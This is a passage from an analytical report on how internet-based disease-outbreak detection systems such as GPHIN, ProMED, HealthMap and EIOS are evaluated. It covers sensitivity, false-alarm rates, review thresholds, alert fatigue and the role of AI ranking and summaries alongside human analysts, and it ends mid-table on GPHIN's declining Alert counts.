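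The first test imitated an analyst's daily work. The evaluators collected every item that the systems had picked up that month as possibly concerning H5N1. There were 1,154, or about 37 a day for a single disease. They left out GPHIN's 366 items because they could not extract them in a usable form. A system got credit only for its first report of an event, and only if that report came before the official one.

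Under these rules, 24 per cent of ProMED's items counted as successes (nine events from 37 items), compared with 3 per cent of MedISys's (11 events from 347 items). Together, the six systems detected 21 of the 29 events from 788 items, a predictive value of just under 3 per cent.

Barboza and colleagues call this an "effective" predictive value. The other 76 to 97 per cent of items were not necessarily false, because a second article about a real outbreak counted as a failure, and so did a correct report that appeared on the same day as the official one. The measure is useful for estimating how much reading it takes to learn something new, but much less useful for estimating how often the systems were wrong. The evaluators did not calculate specificity, because nobody can count the reports on the internet that a system has rightly ignored.

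In the second test, they took each of the 29 known events and searched each system's archive for an earlier report of it.

| System | Human cases (14 events) | Animal outbreaks (15 events) | All 29 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argus | 79% | 67% | 72% |
| HealthMap | 79% | 47% | 62% |
| MedISys | 71% | 40% | 55% |
| BioCaster | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| ProMED | 64% | 33% | 48% |
| GPHIN | 29% | 53% | 41% |
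| PULS | 36% | 40% | 38% |
| All seven combined | 100% | 87% | 93% |

The table is a poor basis for ranking the systems, because one event is worth about seven percentage points in the first two columns, and Barboza and colleagues warn against comparing the systems in pairs. The differences within systems are more interesting. HealthMap did far better on human cases than on animal cases, and GPHIN did far better on animal cases, even though both were looking for the same virus. The evaluators found no explanation for this.

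Sensitivity in the archive search ranged from 38 to 72 per cent, but in the simulation of daily work no system detected more than 38 per cent of the events. Part of the gap comes from the rules, since the first test ignored anything a system had found before 1 March. An evaluator who already knows the disease, the place and the date will also find articles that an analyst might have missed in a crowded list. Testing a detector by searching its archive for known incidents is therefore likely to overstate its performance.

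Individual systems were on average between 2.2 and 7.8 days ahead of the official report. The combination was 10.2 days ahead, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 6.7 to 13.8 days. Its average lead was longer than any individual system's because it used whichever of the seven reports came first for each event.

### How much another system adds

The seven systems together caught 93 per cent of the events, while the best single system caught 72 per cent, which is a good argument for using several. But they should have caught even more together if their misses had been unrelated.

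If all seven systems had the weakest one's sensitivity of 38 per cent and missed events independently, the chance that all seven would miss the same event would be 0.62 to the seventh power, or about 3.5 per cent. Together they would catch about 96.5 per cent of events. The real systems had a lower combined sensitivity than this, even though each was at least as sensitive as the weakest.

This comparison alone is weak evidence of shared blind spots. At a rate of 96.5 per cent, the systems would be expected to catch about 28 of the 29 events, and they caught 27. With a 3.5 per cent chance of missing each event, they would miss two or more about a quarter of the time by luck.

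Using each system's actual sensitivity makes the test much stricter. If the misses were independent, the chance of all seven systems missing an event would be 0.4 per cent, and the chance of this happening for two or more of the 29 events would be below 1 per cent. The systems also tended to miss the same events. Eight of the 29 were caught by one system or none, compared with about one event expected if the misses were independent.

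So the systems probably did share blind spots that month. All seven missed the same two animal outbreaks, perhaps because no newspaper had written about the dead birds. In that case, another web-scanning system would not have helped. But 29 events are too few to prove that the systems shared blind spots or to measure the overlap, particularly as detecting several outbreaks in one country may depend on the same few newspapers, so those outbreaks would provide less evidence than unrelated ones.

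The same French-led team tested a wider range of diseases in *Factors Influencing Performance of Internet-Based Biosurveillance Systems Used in Epidemic Intelligence* (Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues, 2014), its second study. The team took 86 events in 46 countries from the French public health institute's weekly bulletin, leaving out H5N1, and searched six of the seven systems for reports that preceded the bulletin.

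On a simple count, the systems each found between 71 and 85 per cent of the events early. But 39 per cent of the automated systems' early signals came from another system in the study, compared with 1 per cent for the moderated systems. The evaluators therefore also calculated an *intrinsic* sensitivity, which does not count an event as found by a system if its first report came from one of the other five. Intrinsic sensitivity ranged from 43 to 71 per cent (the detailed results put GPHIN at 72). HealthMap's score fell from 85 per cent, the highest on the simple count, to 50 per cent.

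After adjusting for language, region and type of disease, Barboza and colleagues found that moderated systems had 53 per cent higher intrinsic sensitivity than automated ones. They attribute the difference to the human analysts. They may be right, but the measure can understate how much automated systems detect. If HealthMap took a report from ProMED on Monday and found the original newspaper article on Tuesday, it got no credit, even if the bulletin appeared only on Wednesday. The evaluators call intrinsic sensitivity a lower limit.

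Together, the systems had found 84 of the 86 events before the bulletin came out. This figure is hard to interpret because of how the reference list was compiled. The French institute used such systems to find signals, verified them and put the ones that mattered to France in its bulletin. An outbreak that every system missed would therefore have had little chance of appearing on the list. The list also reflected French concerns. Diseases carried by insects or ticks, which threaten France's overseas territories and its blood supply, made up 64 per cent of the events.

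For someone deciding whether to pay for a second detector, the useful number is the share of the first detector's misses that the second one catches. Overall sensitivity doesn't measure this, because a second system with 80 per cent sensitivity adds nothing if it finds only what the first has already found. A system with 30 per cent sensitivity could be worth buying if it covers animal disease or languages that the first leaves out.

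### Counting articles instead of reading them

*Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge, 2022) tested whether the number of news reports alone can reveal outbreaks of seasonal influenza in 24 countries. The study counted the influenza reports that HealthMap collected each week from January 2013 to July 2019, and those in EIOS from November 2017 to December 2019. It then used a statistical method called change-point analysis to find weeks in which the typical number of reports shifted. To date the real outbreaks, it applied the same method to laboratory-confirmed cases in FluNet, WHO's influenza database.

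The report counts rose at some point during 175 of the 238 outbreaks (73.5 per cent), but they detected only 22 (9.2 per cent) within two weeks before or after the start. HealthMap's counts detected no outbreaks on time in 12 countries, and EIOS's detected none on time in 19. In 15 countries, the average outbreak was more than half over by the time the EIOS count rose.

Ganser and colleagues also used a measure of timeliness that can include missed outbreaks. They calculated the share of an outbreak's duration that remained when a system detected it, so an outbreak the system never detected can count as zero. On this measure, HealthMap scored 94 per cent in the United States and 50 per cent in India, where influenza has no clear season.

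The 9.2 per cent figure is alarming, but seasonal influenza is arguably an unfair test for these systems. They are designed to find unusual events, and influenza comes back every year. Editors have little reason to report its first cases, and articles about it share many keywords with articles about colds. An Ebola outbreak would attract attention much sooner. The reference data were also weak in Nigeria, Thailand and Vietnam, where laboratories had confirmed few cases.

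An analyst can act on one article about a strange pneumonia, but a change-point method raises an alarm only when the weekly total changes. Grouping reports by week and by country makes early local news even harder to detect. The study is good evidence against using the volume of reports as an alarm, at least for common diseases, but much weaker evidence about how well analysts detect outbreaks by reading the reports.

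### Why there is no single false-alarm rate

Ganser and colleagues compare HealthMap's average predictive value in their influenza evaluation, 66 per cent, with the 12 per cent it received for human H5N1 cases in the 2013 bird-flu evaluation. The difference reflects how each study defined an alarm, not a fivefold improvement in HealthMap's reliability. In the earlier study, an alarm was an article, and most articles repeated known news or came too late. In the later one, an alarm was a sustained rise in the number of articles, which could be correct even if it came near the end of the outbreak.

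The unit makes just as much difference within one organisation. Over five months in 2023, the Korean agency's EIOS dashboard collected 99,945 items. Staff selected 2,844 of them as signals, and Kim and colleagues count 425 events after verification and assessment. Dividing events by items gives a yield of 0.4 per cent, and dividing events by signals gives 15 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the first describes the raw feed and the second describes what people had already selected from it. (Both are also approximate, because some of the 425 events came through other sources and some were updates on outbreaks already in the database.)

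The second figure is close to that of a very different system, run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Ethiopia. There, 14 per cent of reported signals turned out to be events, according to *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations*. The share was lower for reports from community members and higher for those from the regional health bureau and other organisations, which had already done some checking. A system can therefore improve its predictive value by accepting reports only from officials, but it would then lose the early reports it was set up to collect.

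Error counts also depend on how relevance is defined. Korea counted an outbreak as an event only if it could threaten Korea. Five events that WHO had posted did not meet this standard, although nobody doubted they were real. A system that flagged all five would have been right by WHO's standard, but Korea would have counted five false alarms.

The number of false alarms from BioWatch, a US government network of air samplers used to detect biological attacks, depends on how "false alarm" is defined. According to the National Academies, its laboratories have analysed millions of samples since 2003 and declared positive results in a few dozen cases, none of which is known to have been an attack. The Department of Homeland Security does not call these false positives, because the tests did detect the target DNA, but all of them were false alarms for a city official who needs to know whether an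 attack has taken place.

Reference lists also contain mistakes. In *Towards cross-lingual alerting for bursty epidemic events*, Collier (2011) tested BioCaster's news feed on 16 combinations of a disease and a country, using ProMED's posts as the reference. An alarm counted as correct if ProMED posted about the same outbreak that day or within the next seven days. On 6 March 2010, BioCaster picked up a Spanish version of an Angolan news agency's report of eight cholera deaths. ProMED cited the same agency report 13 days later, on 19 March, so the scoring rule counted BioCaster's report as a false positive.

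Collier points out the error and calls ProMED a "silver" standard instead of a gold one. The same error can occur whenever evaluators score a fast system against a slower one. The earliest and most valuable detections are the most likely to fall outside the time window, and a true report of an outbreak that the government never admits will always count as false.

Some alarms have no known outcome. *Analytic Biosurveillance Methods for Resource-Limited Settings* (Burkom, Elbert and colleagues, 2014) uses "background alarm" instead of "false alarm" because health departments never investigate many of their alerts. If reviewers close 100 alarms, confirm ten, disprove 30 and never investigate the other 60, the predictive value could be anything from 10 to 70 per cent. Recording the 60 as false would make the detector look worse than the evidence supports, and leaving them out would hide the uncertainty.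 It would be best to report all three counts and investigate a random sample of the 60.

A published false-alarm rate is usable only if it comes with the unit counted, the reference list, the time window and the definition of a relevant event.

### What evaluators have left out

Few evaluations provide all of this. *A Review of Evaluations of Electronic Event-Based Biosurveillance Systems* (Gajewski, Peterson and colleagues, 2014) found 20 published evaluations of 11 systems. Only ten of the evaluations quantified any important characteristic. Evaluators looked at timeliness, the systems' main selling point, for ten of the 11 systems, but at data quality and validity for only four and cost for two. None of the evaluations identified a specific public health decision, action or outcome that resulted from a system's output.

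A later and broader review reached a more favourable result. *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks* (Meckawy, Stuckler and colleagues, 2022) covered 68 studies of warning systems, including many that use hospital records or telephone helplines instead of news. It found that the system had worked effectively on its own in 42 of them, but it counted very different kinds of evidence as showing effectiveness. One Italian system qualified with measured sensitivity and specificity above 90 per cent, while a British one qualified partly because it had the potential to identify severe outbreaks and would continue to run for several years. Counting such studies equally is a poor guide to how often warning systems work, especially as people who build a system that fails have less reason to publish.

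Even a perfect score may provide very little information. The Early Alerting and Reporting project, for which the 2013 bird-flu study was done, put the output of seven monitoring systems on one website. Analysts from several countries took turns searching it for signs that somebody had released a disease on purpose. According to *Interfacing a biosurveillance portal and an international network of institutional analysts* (2014), the analysts missed no intentional releases and issued no false alarms during the test period.

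Deliberate releases are extremely rare. If none occurred during the test, TP and FN are both zero, so sensitivity is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. An office that never issued a warning would have had the same record as the analysts. The absence of false alarms is still informative, because the analysts were reading a noisy stream of real outbreaks and did not mistake any for an attack. But it does not show whether they would have recognised a real attack.

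A few real events would not have helped much. A detector that catches all three events in a test could still have a true miss rate as high as 63 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 30 events without a miss, the upper limit is about 10 per cent, and after 300 it is about 1 per cent. For larger numbers, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of events. Organisations that watch for very rare events cannot wait for 300 of them, but they can plant realistic test cases in the stream without telling the reviewers and count how many go undetected. This measures only how well the system finds cases that its testers can imagine, but it is still much more informative than a year without events.

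### Setting a threshold

Someone has to decide what score an item needs before a person reviews it. That decision depends on the consequences of a miss, the consequences of a false alarm, and how much reviewers can read.

Let *M* be the harm that the organisation could avoid by catching a real event, and *F* the cost of reviewing an item that turns out to be nothing. If an item has a probability *q* of being real, a review is worthwhile when *q* × *M* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *F*. The threshold is therefore:

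- Review the item if *q* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing an outbreak is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, reviewers should look at any signal with more than about a 2 per cent chance of being real, and the threshold falls to about 0.1 per cent if a miss is 1,000 times as bad. Nobody knows the exact ratio, but a rough estimate is a better basis for a cut-off than picking 0.5 or 0.9 because it looks sensible. To choose a ratio, the people in charge also have to state how many wasted reviews they would accept to catch one more outbreak.

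The harm from a false alarm depends on what it triggers. If an analyst only has to read an article, it takes a minute or so. If it leads to a public warning, a false or exaggerated alarm could cost billions, as the plague reports from Surat did. The threshold for internal review should therefore be far lower than the threshold for a public warning. The harm from a miss also varies, so it makes sense to set separate thresholds for different kinds of event. Many misses are delays, and their harm depends on how fast the disease spreads and how soon another source would report it.

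The formula requires a true probability, and a filter's score often isn't one. If it were, about one in ten items that score 0.1 would be real. If only one in 200 is, the score can still be used to rank items, but the filter's owner has to convert it to a probability before using it in the formula. Checking whether scores match probabilities takes a lot of reviewed items, because real events are so rare among low-scoring items.

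Averages can also mislead. If 3.5 per cent of a filter's alarms are real, it may seem to pass a 2 per cent threshold, but the share could be far below 2 per cent among the items just above its cut-off. The more useful measure is how many extra events the organisation finds for the extra items it reads.

The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, has measured this for its own use of EIOS. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) compares two sets of sources over two weeks in July 2023. The duty officer screened the usual 56 sources, and an evaluator screened more than 1,000.

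| | Usual 56 sources | More than 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in two weeks | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Threats caught on the day, out of 20 that the team reported | 15 | 16 |
| Threats caught per 1,000 articles | 13.2 | 0.5 |

The larger set had 31 times as many articles. With the extra 34,408 articles, the institute would have caught one more threat on the day and gained a median of half a day in timeliness. Reading them would take about 96 hours even at ten seconds each, which is more than one person's full working time for the fortnight. Most of the five threats that the usual sources missed on the day appeared in those sources later.

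Martín-Sánchez and colleagues concluded that the smaller set struck the better balance, and these figures seem to support them. However, the comparison used only threats that the team itself had reported, so a threat that everybody missed would not be counted against either set. There were also only 20 threats, which leaves a wide confidence interval for the usual sources, from 53 to 88 per cent. The evaluation also found that 21 of the 56 usual sources were no longer supplying articles and that seven sources in the larger set looked worth adding. Updating the list would take less work than reading everything.

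Reviewers' capacity can matter more than either cost. In the earlier example, the filter passed 181 articles a day, including about six of the seven that mattered. Suppose that the team can read only 100. If they read 100 of the 181 at random, they will see just over half of the six, and the real sensitivity of the filter and the team together will be about 50 per cent, not 90. Now suppose that a stricter cut-off reduces the filter's sensitivity to 80 per cent and raises its specificity to 98 per cent. It will pass about 75 articles a day, the team will read them all, and the combined sensitivity will be 80 per cent. The filter that looks worse on paper finds more outbreaks. (Reading the highest scores first would also help, and too many useless alarms can wear down reviewers' attention as well as their time.)

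Collier faced the same choice when comparing five statistical methods for raising alarms from BioCaster's news counts. Using news in 13 languages, the most sensitive method caught 87 per cent of events but raised 26.6 alarms per 100 days for each disease and country. A stricter method, which compared each day's count with the average of a recent week, raised 7.1 alarms but caught only 54 per cent of events. The most sensitive method also had the highest F1 score, but Collier preferred one with 67 per cent sensitivity and 12 alarms, because the most sensitive method's many false alarms could make users stop responding. F1 gives equal weight to sensitivity and predictive value, and does not account for how many people are available to read the alarms.

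When the cost rule flags more items than staff can review, the organisation can raise the threshold, but it can also add staff. Raising the threshold leaves unread some items that the organisation itself estimates are worth more than they cost to review. If the rule flags 181 items a day and the team can review 100, the other 81 are a reason to hire another analyst. A manager who decides against hiring should record how many real events the organisation expects to miss as a result, and have someone read a sample of the unread items to check that estimate.

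## How human analysts sort the machine's output

For each article that GPHIN's software passes on, an analyst decides whether to drop it, log it in the database, include it in the Daily Report, or escalate it as a possible GPHIN Alert. Most of these decisions are quick and have few consequences. But dropping the wrong article can delay the response to an outbreak, and escalating the wrong one can take up the time of nearly 1,000 recipients.

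### What an analyst checks

Analysts start by considering the source. GPHIN's analysts have learned which outlets tend to be reliable, and the Public Health Agency of Canada panel counts this knowledge among their main skills. Several analysts also hold medical degrees, and others on the team know nursing, chemistry, botany or toxicology.

If the software has translated the article, an analyst who reads the original language can check the translation. Suppose a Spanish-language radio station reports on its website that 11 factory workers are "intoxicados". A poor translation might use "intoxicated", which suggests they were drunk, but the Spanish word means poisoned.

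The analyst then looks for corroboration, preferably in the local language. Two newspapers that quote the same mayor count as one source, even if their wording differs. Two independent articles still do not amount to verification in WHO's sense, because nobody has yet checked with the hospital. GPHIN leaves that step to WHO for events abroad. Its analysts can establish that a credible outlet has reported 11 poisoned workers, but they usually cannot confirm that the report is accurate.

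### GPHIN's questions, applied to an invented report

In October 2020, GPHIN adopted a written procedure for deciding when to issue an Alert. Four of its eight questions come from the International Health Regulations, and GPHIN and its parent agency added the other four. The table applies all eight to a longer version of the radio story, in which the workers pack fruit for export at a plant near a border. They fell ill within a day of one another, with vomiting and fever, and two have died. The hospital does not know the cause.

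| Question | Answer for the invented report |
|---|---|
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes. Healthy adults at one workplace fell ill almost together. |
| Is the public health impact serious? | Yes. Two of the 11 have died. |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Unknown. An infection could cross the border with workers, and a poison could cross it in the fruit. |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Yes. Importing countries might block the fruit. |
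| Is the source credible, or does other information support it? | Partly. The station has a good record, but no other outlet has the story. |
| Is the agent unknown, or likely to cause an epidemic? | Yes. The cause is unknown. |
| Is a large proportion of the country's population likely to be affected? | No, on present evidence. |
| Are effective control measures available and practicable? | Unknown until somebody identifies the cause. |

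Under the procedure, analysts also decide which Canadian officials to tell directly (in this case, those responsible for imported food), whether to inform a country or organisation in some other way, and what further information would resolve the matter. For this report, laboratory results and a list of the pesticides used at the plant would help most.

The regulations require a government to notify WHO if the answer to any two of the first four questions is yes. GPHIN's procedure, as the panel describes it, has no such minimum, so the analysts on shift discuss the answers with the senior epidemiologist. For the invented report, the answer to three of the first four questions is clearly yes, so the analysts would probably propose an Alert, which a director would then have to approve.

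The last two questions in the table are of little help at the start of an outbreak. Almost no outbreak threatens a large proportion of a country in its first week, so a "no" to that question provides little reassurance. Nobody can say whether control measures will work against an unidentified agent. A team that uses a list like this should record "unknown" as a separate answer and treat it as a reason to find out more. Otherwise, analysts may count it as a "no" and treat the most unusual events as the least urgent.

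### What a ProMED expert adds

ProMED uses more expert time on each report, because moderators and subject experts review it before subscribers see it. They are also far more selective. In the 2007 account, they produced a post from at most about one e-mail in ten, while GPHIN's analysts publish roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the articles they review.

If the fruit-plant story reached ProMED, a moderator might pass it to a toxicologist. The toxicologist could comment that sudden vomiting fits poisoning by a common group of pesticides but fever does not, and that a blood test for cholinesterase, the enzyme these pesticides block, would help show whether they were the cause. The radio report gave the symptoms and the deaths but no explanation for them. A doctor near the plant who read the comment would know which symptoms to look for and which test result to send back.

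Experts can also be wrong, and a confident comment may persuade readers more than the evidence justifies. Keeping the comment separate from the original report lets readers judge each on its own.

### How much time each article gets

If six analysts each worked 7.5 hours, they would have about 46 seconds for each of GPHIN's 3,500 articles. They would have about 34 seconds if the Daily Report and other duties took two hours of each analyst's day. These staffing figures are assumptions to show the scale of the task, not GPHIN's actual roster.

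In practice, analysts would spend more time on some articles than on others. Suppose they reject 90 per cent of them after a 20-second glance at the headline and first few lines, which takes 17.5 of the 45 hours. If 35 of the remaining 350 articles need half an hour of searching each, they take another 17.5 hours, which leaves just under two minutes for each of the other 315. Most of the articles that analysts mistakenly reject would probably be lost at the first glance, so a misleading headline or a clumsy translation could matter more than anything the analysts do later.

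GPHIN has no analysts on duty at night, on Saturdays, or before 2 pm Eastern time on Sundays. That leaves 68 of the 168 hours in a week unstaffed. The longest gap lasts 38 hours, from midnight at the end of Friday to 2 pm on Sunday.

The gaps can fall during the day elsewhere in the world. In winter, midnight to 6 am Eastern time is 1 pm to 7 pm in Beijing. GPHIN's duty analyst picked up the first reports of what became COVID-19 at 10:30 pm on a Monday, 90 minutes before the evening shift ended. On this schedule, an article that arrived two hours later would have waited until morning, and one that arrived late on a Friday night could have waited until Sunday afternoon.

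### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention when reviewers see too many alarms of little value. These alarms take up time and change what reviewers expect. Someone who has dismissed 200 alarms in a row will reasonably expect the next one to be useless too, and may dismiss it without reading it.

Most experts who spoke to the Canadian panel preferred some false alarms to missing the start of a pandemic. That preference is sensible for any single signal, but a policy of accepting false alarms only works while people still read the alarms carefully. The number of false alarms an organisation can tolerate therefore depends partly on how they affect its reviewers' attention.

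The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States encountered this problem with health statistics. It collects figures on cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and its reviewers look for values that might indicate an outbreak or a reporting error. In *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2026), presented at AAAI, a large AI conference, the group describes rebuilding several existing alarm systems and getting tens of thousands of alerts. (One paper they cite asks in its title what anybody can do with 35,000 statistical alerts a week.)

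The group receives up to 5 million data points a day. If nearly all are normal and a test wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of them, it still produces up to about 5,000 false alerts a day.

Joshi and colleagues identify two further problems with fixed-threshold alarms. A value just above the threshold produces the same alert as an extreme one, so reviewers cannot see where to start. When engineers adjust thresholds to match what reviewers say they want, the system increasingly finds the kinds of event reviewers already know about. Delphi's reviewers also could not tell whether a run of dull alerts meant a calm day or a badly set threshold, and they lost interest and went back to looking through charts by hand.

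### Ranking data points instead of sending alarms

The group then built a system that ranks data points in a single list instead of sending alerts. Its software scores each point by how far it departs from the value expected in its context. Reviewers start at the top and stop when they judge the rest not worth their time. For each row, they can open a map and a chart that compares, for example, one county with its neighbours and its state. They then record the type of event, its severity, and whether the highlighted data point was its source.

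Five public health departments took part in interviews and design sessions over two years. Three reviewers, three engineers and three methodologists then met at least every two weeks for 18 months. They first tried a simple prototype for more than 30 weeks, then tested the full system in daily use for three months. During this test they added features one at a time, starting with filters, then panels that show where high scores cluster, and then a display of how scores change when agencies revise old figures. The group registered its evaluation plan in advance.

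Reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as they had with the charts and five times as fast as with the prototype. They now recorded up to 49 events in a session, compared with one or two with the charts. They also spent more time on each row, which the group interprets as a sign of engagement. Reviewers more often linked separate events into a larger pattern, such as repeated jumps in respiratory illness across several counties in Puerto Rico. They had recorded no such patterns with the charts and two with the prototype.

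These gains are impressive, but the comparison is narrower than the title suggests. The abstract compares the system with "traditional alert-based methods", but the 54-fold figure comes from a comparison with manual searching. The study shows that a ranked list works better than scrolling through charts. It does not measure how much replacing alarms with a list reduces reviewers' fatigue or inattention. The three reviewers had also helped to design the system and used its versions one after another, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. An increase in recorded events also does not necessarily mean that reviewers found more of the important ones.

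The evidence on accuracy is weaker still. Reviewers corrected at least three of their records with the prototype and none with the new system. Joshi and colleagues take this as a sign of quality, but it could equally mean that nobody rechecked the records. A reviewer who thought a data point mattered because it ranked high would have had little reason to change the record later.

In about 14 per cent of the events that reviewers evaluated, the highlighted data point was close to the real event but not the event itself. This supports keeping people involved, because a reviewer could find the real event in the surrounding data, whereas an automatic message about the highlighted point would have been slightly wrong.

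Ranking should suit news articles too, though Delphi tested it only on numerical data. A team that can read 1,000 articles would do better to read the 1,000 most promising than the first 1,000 to arrive. But ranking does not let people read more articles, and the cut-off moves to wherever the reviewer stops. The group believes that reviewers failed to reach far more events than they misjudged. Any team that uses a ranked list should record how far down each reviewer got and have somebody check a random sample from below that point.

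### Whether AI assistance saves time

AI can also summarise the articles for the analyst. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science department, tested this kind of work in exploratory research announced in August 2026. According to the centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026), AI can help bring together scattered outbreak information faster than manual review. The centre added that people must oversee such tools before anyone uses them in real surveillance.

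Its reasons are clearer from *The Digital Health Perspectives* (2026), which the centre published a month earlier. The centre's researchers used language models to extract facts from material in EIOS, including ProMED posts and WHO's outbreak reports, and to write connected accounts of health threats from those reports. They note that the models sometimes invent facts, are slow to take in new knowledge, and reach answers in ways users cannot inspect. The report also warns that such tools could spread medical misinformation and serve some populations worse than others. It concludes that technology should speed up the work without taking over "ultimate human responsibility".

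An invented fact is especially hard to catch in a summary, because an analyst who reads only the summary has nothing to compare it with. Linking each statement to its source sentence would help. Slow learning matters most with a new disease, because the model's training data doesn't include it. These are good reasons for caution, but they are a judgement about risk, whereas the speed advantage is a research finding.

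A small randomised trial in Japan measured the time saved more precisely. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, four doctors and a pharmacist at a national infectious-disease centre extracted facts from papers on mpox, sometimes from the papers alone and sometimes with summaries written by o3, an OpenAI model. Across the 20 tasks they completed, the average time was 27.5 minutes with the summaries and 34.5 minutes without.

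After adjusting for differences between people and papers, the estimated saving in the trial was 7.9 minutes. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster, so there may have been no saving. The trial also used scientific papers, which are longer and tidier than local news. Current models are better than o3 and would probably save more time. But the reviewers still needed almost half an hour, even though a model can write a summary in well under a minute. They presumably spent much of that time reading and checking, which a faster model would not shorten unless reviewers trusted it enough to check less.

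### How much to automate

*AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases* (Yang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues for going much further, with teams of AI agents working around the clock as "digital epidemiologists". In its invented example, one agent notices social media posts about severe coughs and dying poultry in a province, finds an unidentified virus in the same area's sewage data, and connects the two. Yang and colleagues argue that human epidemiologists are slow and expensive and that the quality of their work varies with their expertise. They still want human oversight to be mandatory, but they disagree with the Canadian panel about how much people should do before the final decision.

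The strongest evidence for automation concerns volume. India's Health Sentinel processes far more articles each day than any team could read, and in 2024 it supplied nearly all the events that the country's surveillance team published. GPHIN's software already runs on Saturdays, but without analysts' judgement. GPHIN could test whether software can supply that judgement by running a model on weekday articles, without showing analysts the results, and comparing its decisions with theirs.

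Cost is a weaker argument for an organisation of GPHIN's size. In 2020–21, GPHIN spent about 1.17 million Canadian dollars on salaries for 12.2 full-time positions, or roughly 96,000 dollars each. Keeping one person on duty for all 68 unstaffed hours a week would take 1.8 positions at 37.5 hours each. That would cost about 175,000 dollars a year before leave and night premiums, or some 6 per cent of GPHIN's total spending. It might cost less to have the software wake an on-call analyst for the most alarming articles. A health ministry with a single epidemiologist, however, may have to choose between automated night cover and none.

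The case for analysts relies more on expert opinion. Experts told the Canadian panel that software cannot replace the combination of specialist knowledge and human judgement. They knew the work well, and some did it themselves, but the panel only interviewed them and did not run an experiment. It also reported in 2021, and language models have improved greatly since. The best measurement in favour of analysts comes from Barboza and colleagues, who found that moderated systems were more sensitive than automated ones, but their study appeared in 2014, when automated systems were far cruder than they are today.

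Knowing many languages used to be one of the analysts' clearest advantages. GPHIN's team works in nine languages, while the model behind BEACON, the outbreak-reporting service in Boston, was trained on material in 31. It is plausible that analysts still understand local politics, slang and the reputation of a small newspaper better than a model does, but the studies discussed here do not test this.

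Accountability is a separate argument for human review, because measuring accuracy doesn't determine who should answer for a decision. The people who use Delphi's data would commit resources only to findings that a person had verified. Officials who have to justify closing a market will probably want human verification too. But a reviewer's approval provides little accountability if the reviewer had 46 seconds to decide and no practical way to disagree with the software.

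Agencies are still investing in people as well as software. The European Union's disease-control agency, ECDC, and Italy's national health institute trained 40 epidemiologists and technical experts in November 2026, according to ECDC's *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance platform* (2026). The trainees will use Epi+, a multilingual event-based surveillance platform due to start in nine pilot countries in 2027.

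The most important practical disagreement is about what the software may hold back. Yang and colleagues would have it alert human experts only when several indicators agree. This would reduce false alarms, but it would also hold back the fruit-plant report, which rests on one radio station. Agreement between sources can also mislead, since several articles may repeat the same original report, a problem their own article lists as "circular reporting". It would be safer for the software to search for corroboration and rank corroborated items higher, while still showing analysts severe reports that have none.

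Software should read, translate, group and search the news day and night, and people should decide what to escalate. People should also see any report of a severe and unexplained event, even if the software gives it a low score. This division is sensible until somebody compares analysts alone, software alone and the two together on the same stream of news.

### Testing whether reviewers rely too much on the score

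A human reviewer helps only if they sometimes overrule the machine. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may *anchor* on a ranking, letting it shape their judgement before they have looked at the evidence. They suggest that carefully recording each event reduces anchoring, but describe the evidence for this as anecdotal. BEACON's editors, who start from drafts by AI agents, face a similar risk.

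Seeded test cases, which are planted to reveal missed events, can also be used to measure how much the machine's score influences analysts. Suppose a tester takes 40 articles about past outbreaks, changes the names and dates, and spreads them over a month. The tester gives 20 of them, chosen at random, a high machine score and the other 20 a low one. If analysts escalate 18 of the high-scored articles and 11 of the low-scored ones, the rates are 90 and 55 per cent. Because the scores were assigned at random, the difference of 35 percentage points estimates the score's influence. With so few cases, the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 to 60 points.

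Some influence is reasonable, since a good score contains information. To find out whether it does harm, the tester needs a third group of articles with no score. If analysts escalate 80 per cent of those but only 55 per cent of the low-scored ones, wrong scores are causing them to miss outbreaks. The tester should also include irrelevant articles with high scores, to see how often analysts escalate them.

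A case's position in a ranked list also affects whether reviewers catch it. A tester could check this by placing equally serious cases at rows 5, 30 and 100. If reviewers catch the first but never reach the last, telling them to concentrate will not help, because they need a shorter list or more time.

Forty test articles add little reading, since they are about 0.05 per cent of what GPHIN's analysts review in a month of weekdays. The main risk is that an invented outbreak gets into the database or an Alert. Somebody on every shift should hold the list of planted items, and the software should block them from being sent outside the organisation. Analysts should know that they are being tested, but not which articles are tests, and managers should use the results to fix the display, the workload or the score. If analysts expect punishment for a miss, they will escalate everything and shift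 the alert fatigue to the recipients.

A simpler check is to have the software hide the score on a random one in 50 real articles, or about 70 a day at GPHIN, and compare the team's decisions on those with its decisions on the rest. If hiding the score makes no difference, analysts are either judging for themselves or ignoring the score. If it makes a large difference, a second analyst can review the articles in both groups without seeing the scores to find out which decisions were better.

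## Who may issue an alert and who must act on it

GPHIN's analysts can decide that a report deserves an Alert, but they need a manager's permission to send it. They sent almost no Alerts in 2019 and 2020. The Minister of Health ordered an independent review in response to a series of articles on GPHIN's decline in The Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN)* (2021), a briefing note for question period in Parliament. The review panel's two reports and a separate audit describe a warning system that kept detecting outbreaks but largely stopped warning people abroad about them.

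### How GPHIN's Alerts dried up

The yearly counts below come from the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Interim report for the review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network* (2021). The details of the Uganda and tick-bite Alerts come from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2021).

| Year | Alerts | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 887 | Largely the H1N1 influenza pandemic |
| 2013 | 198 | The year of the H7N9 bird-flu outbreak |
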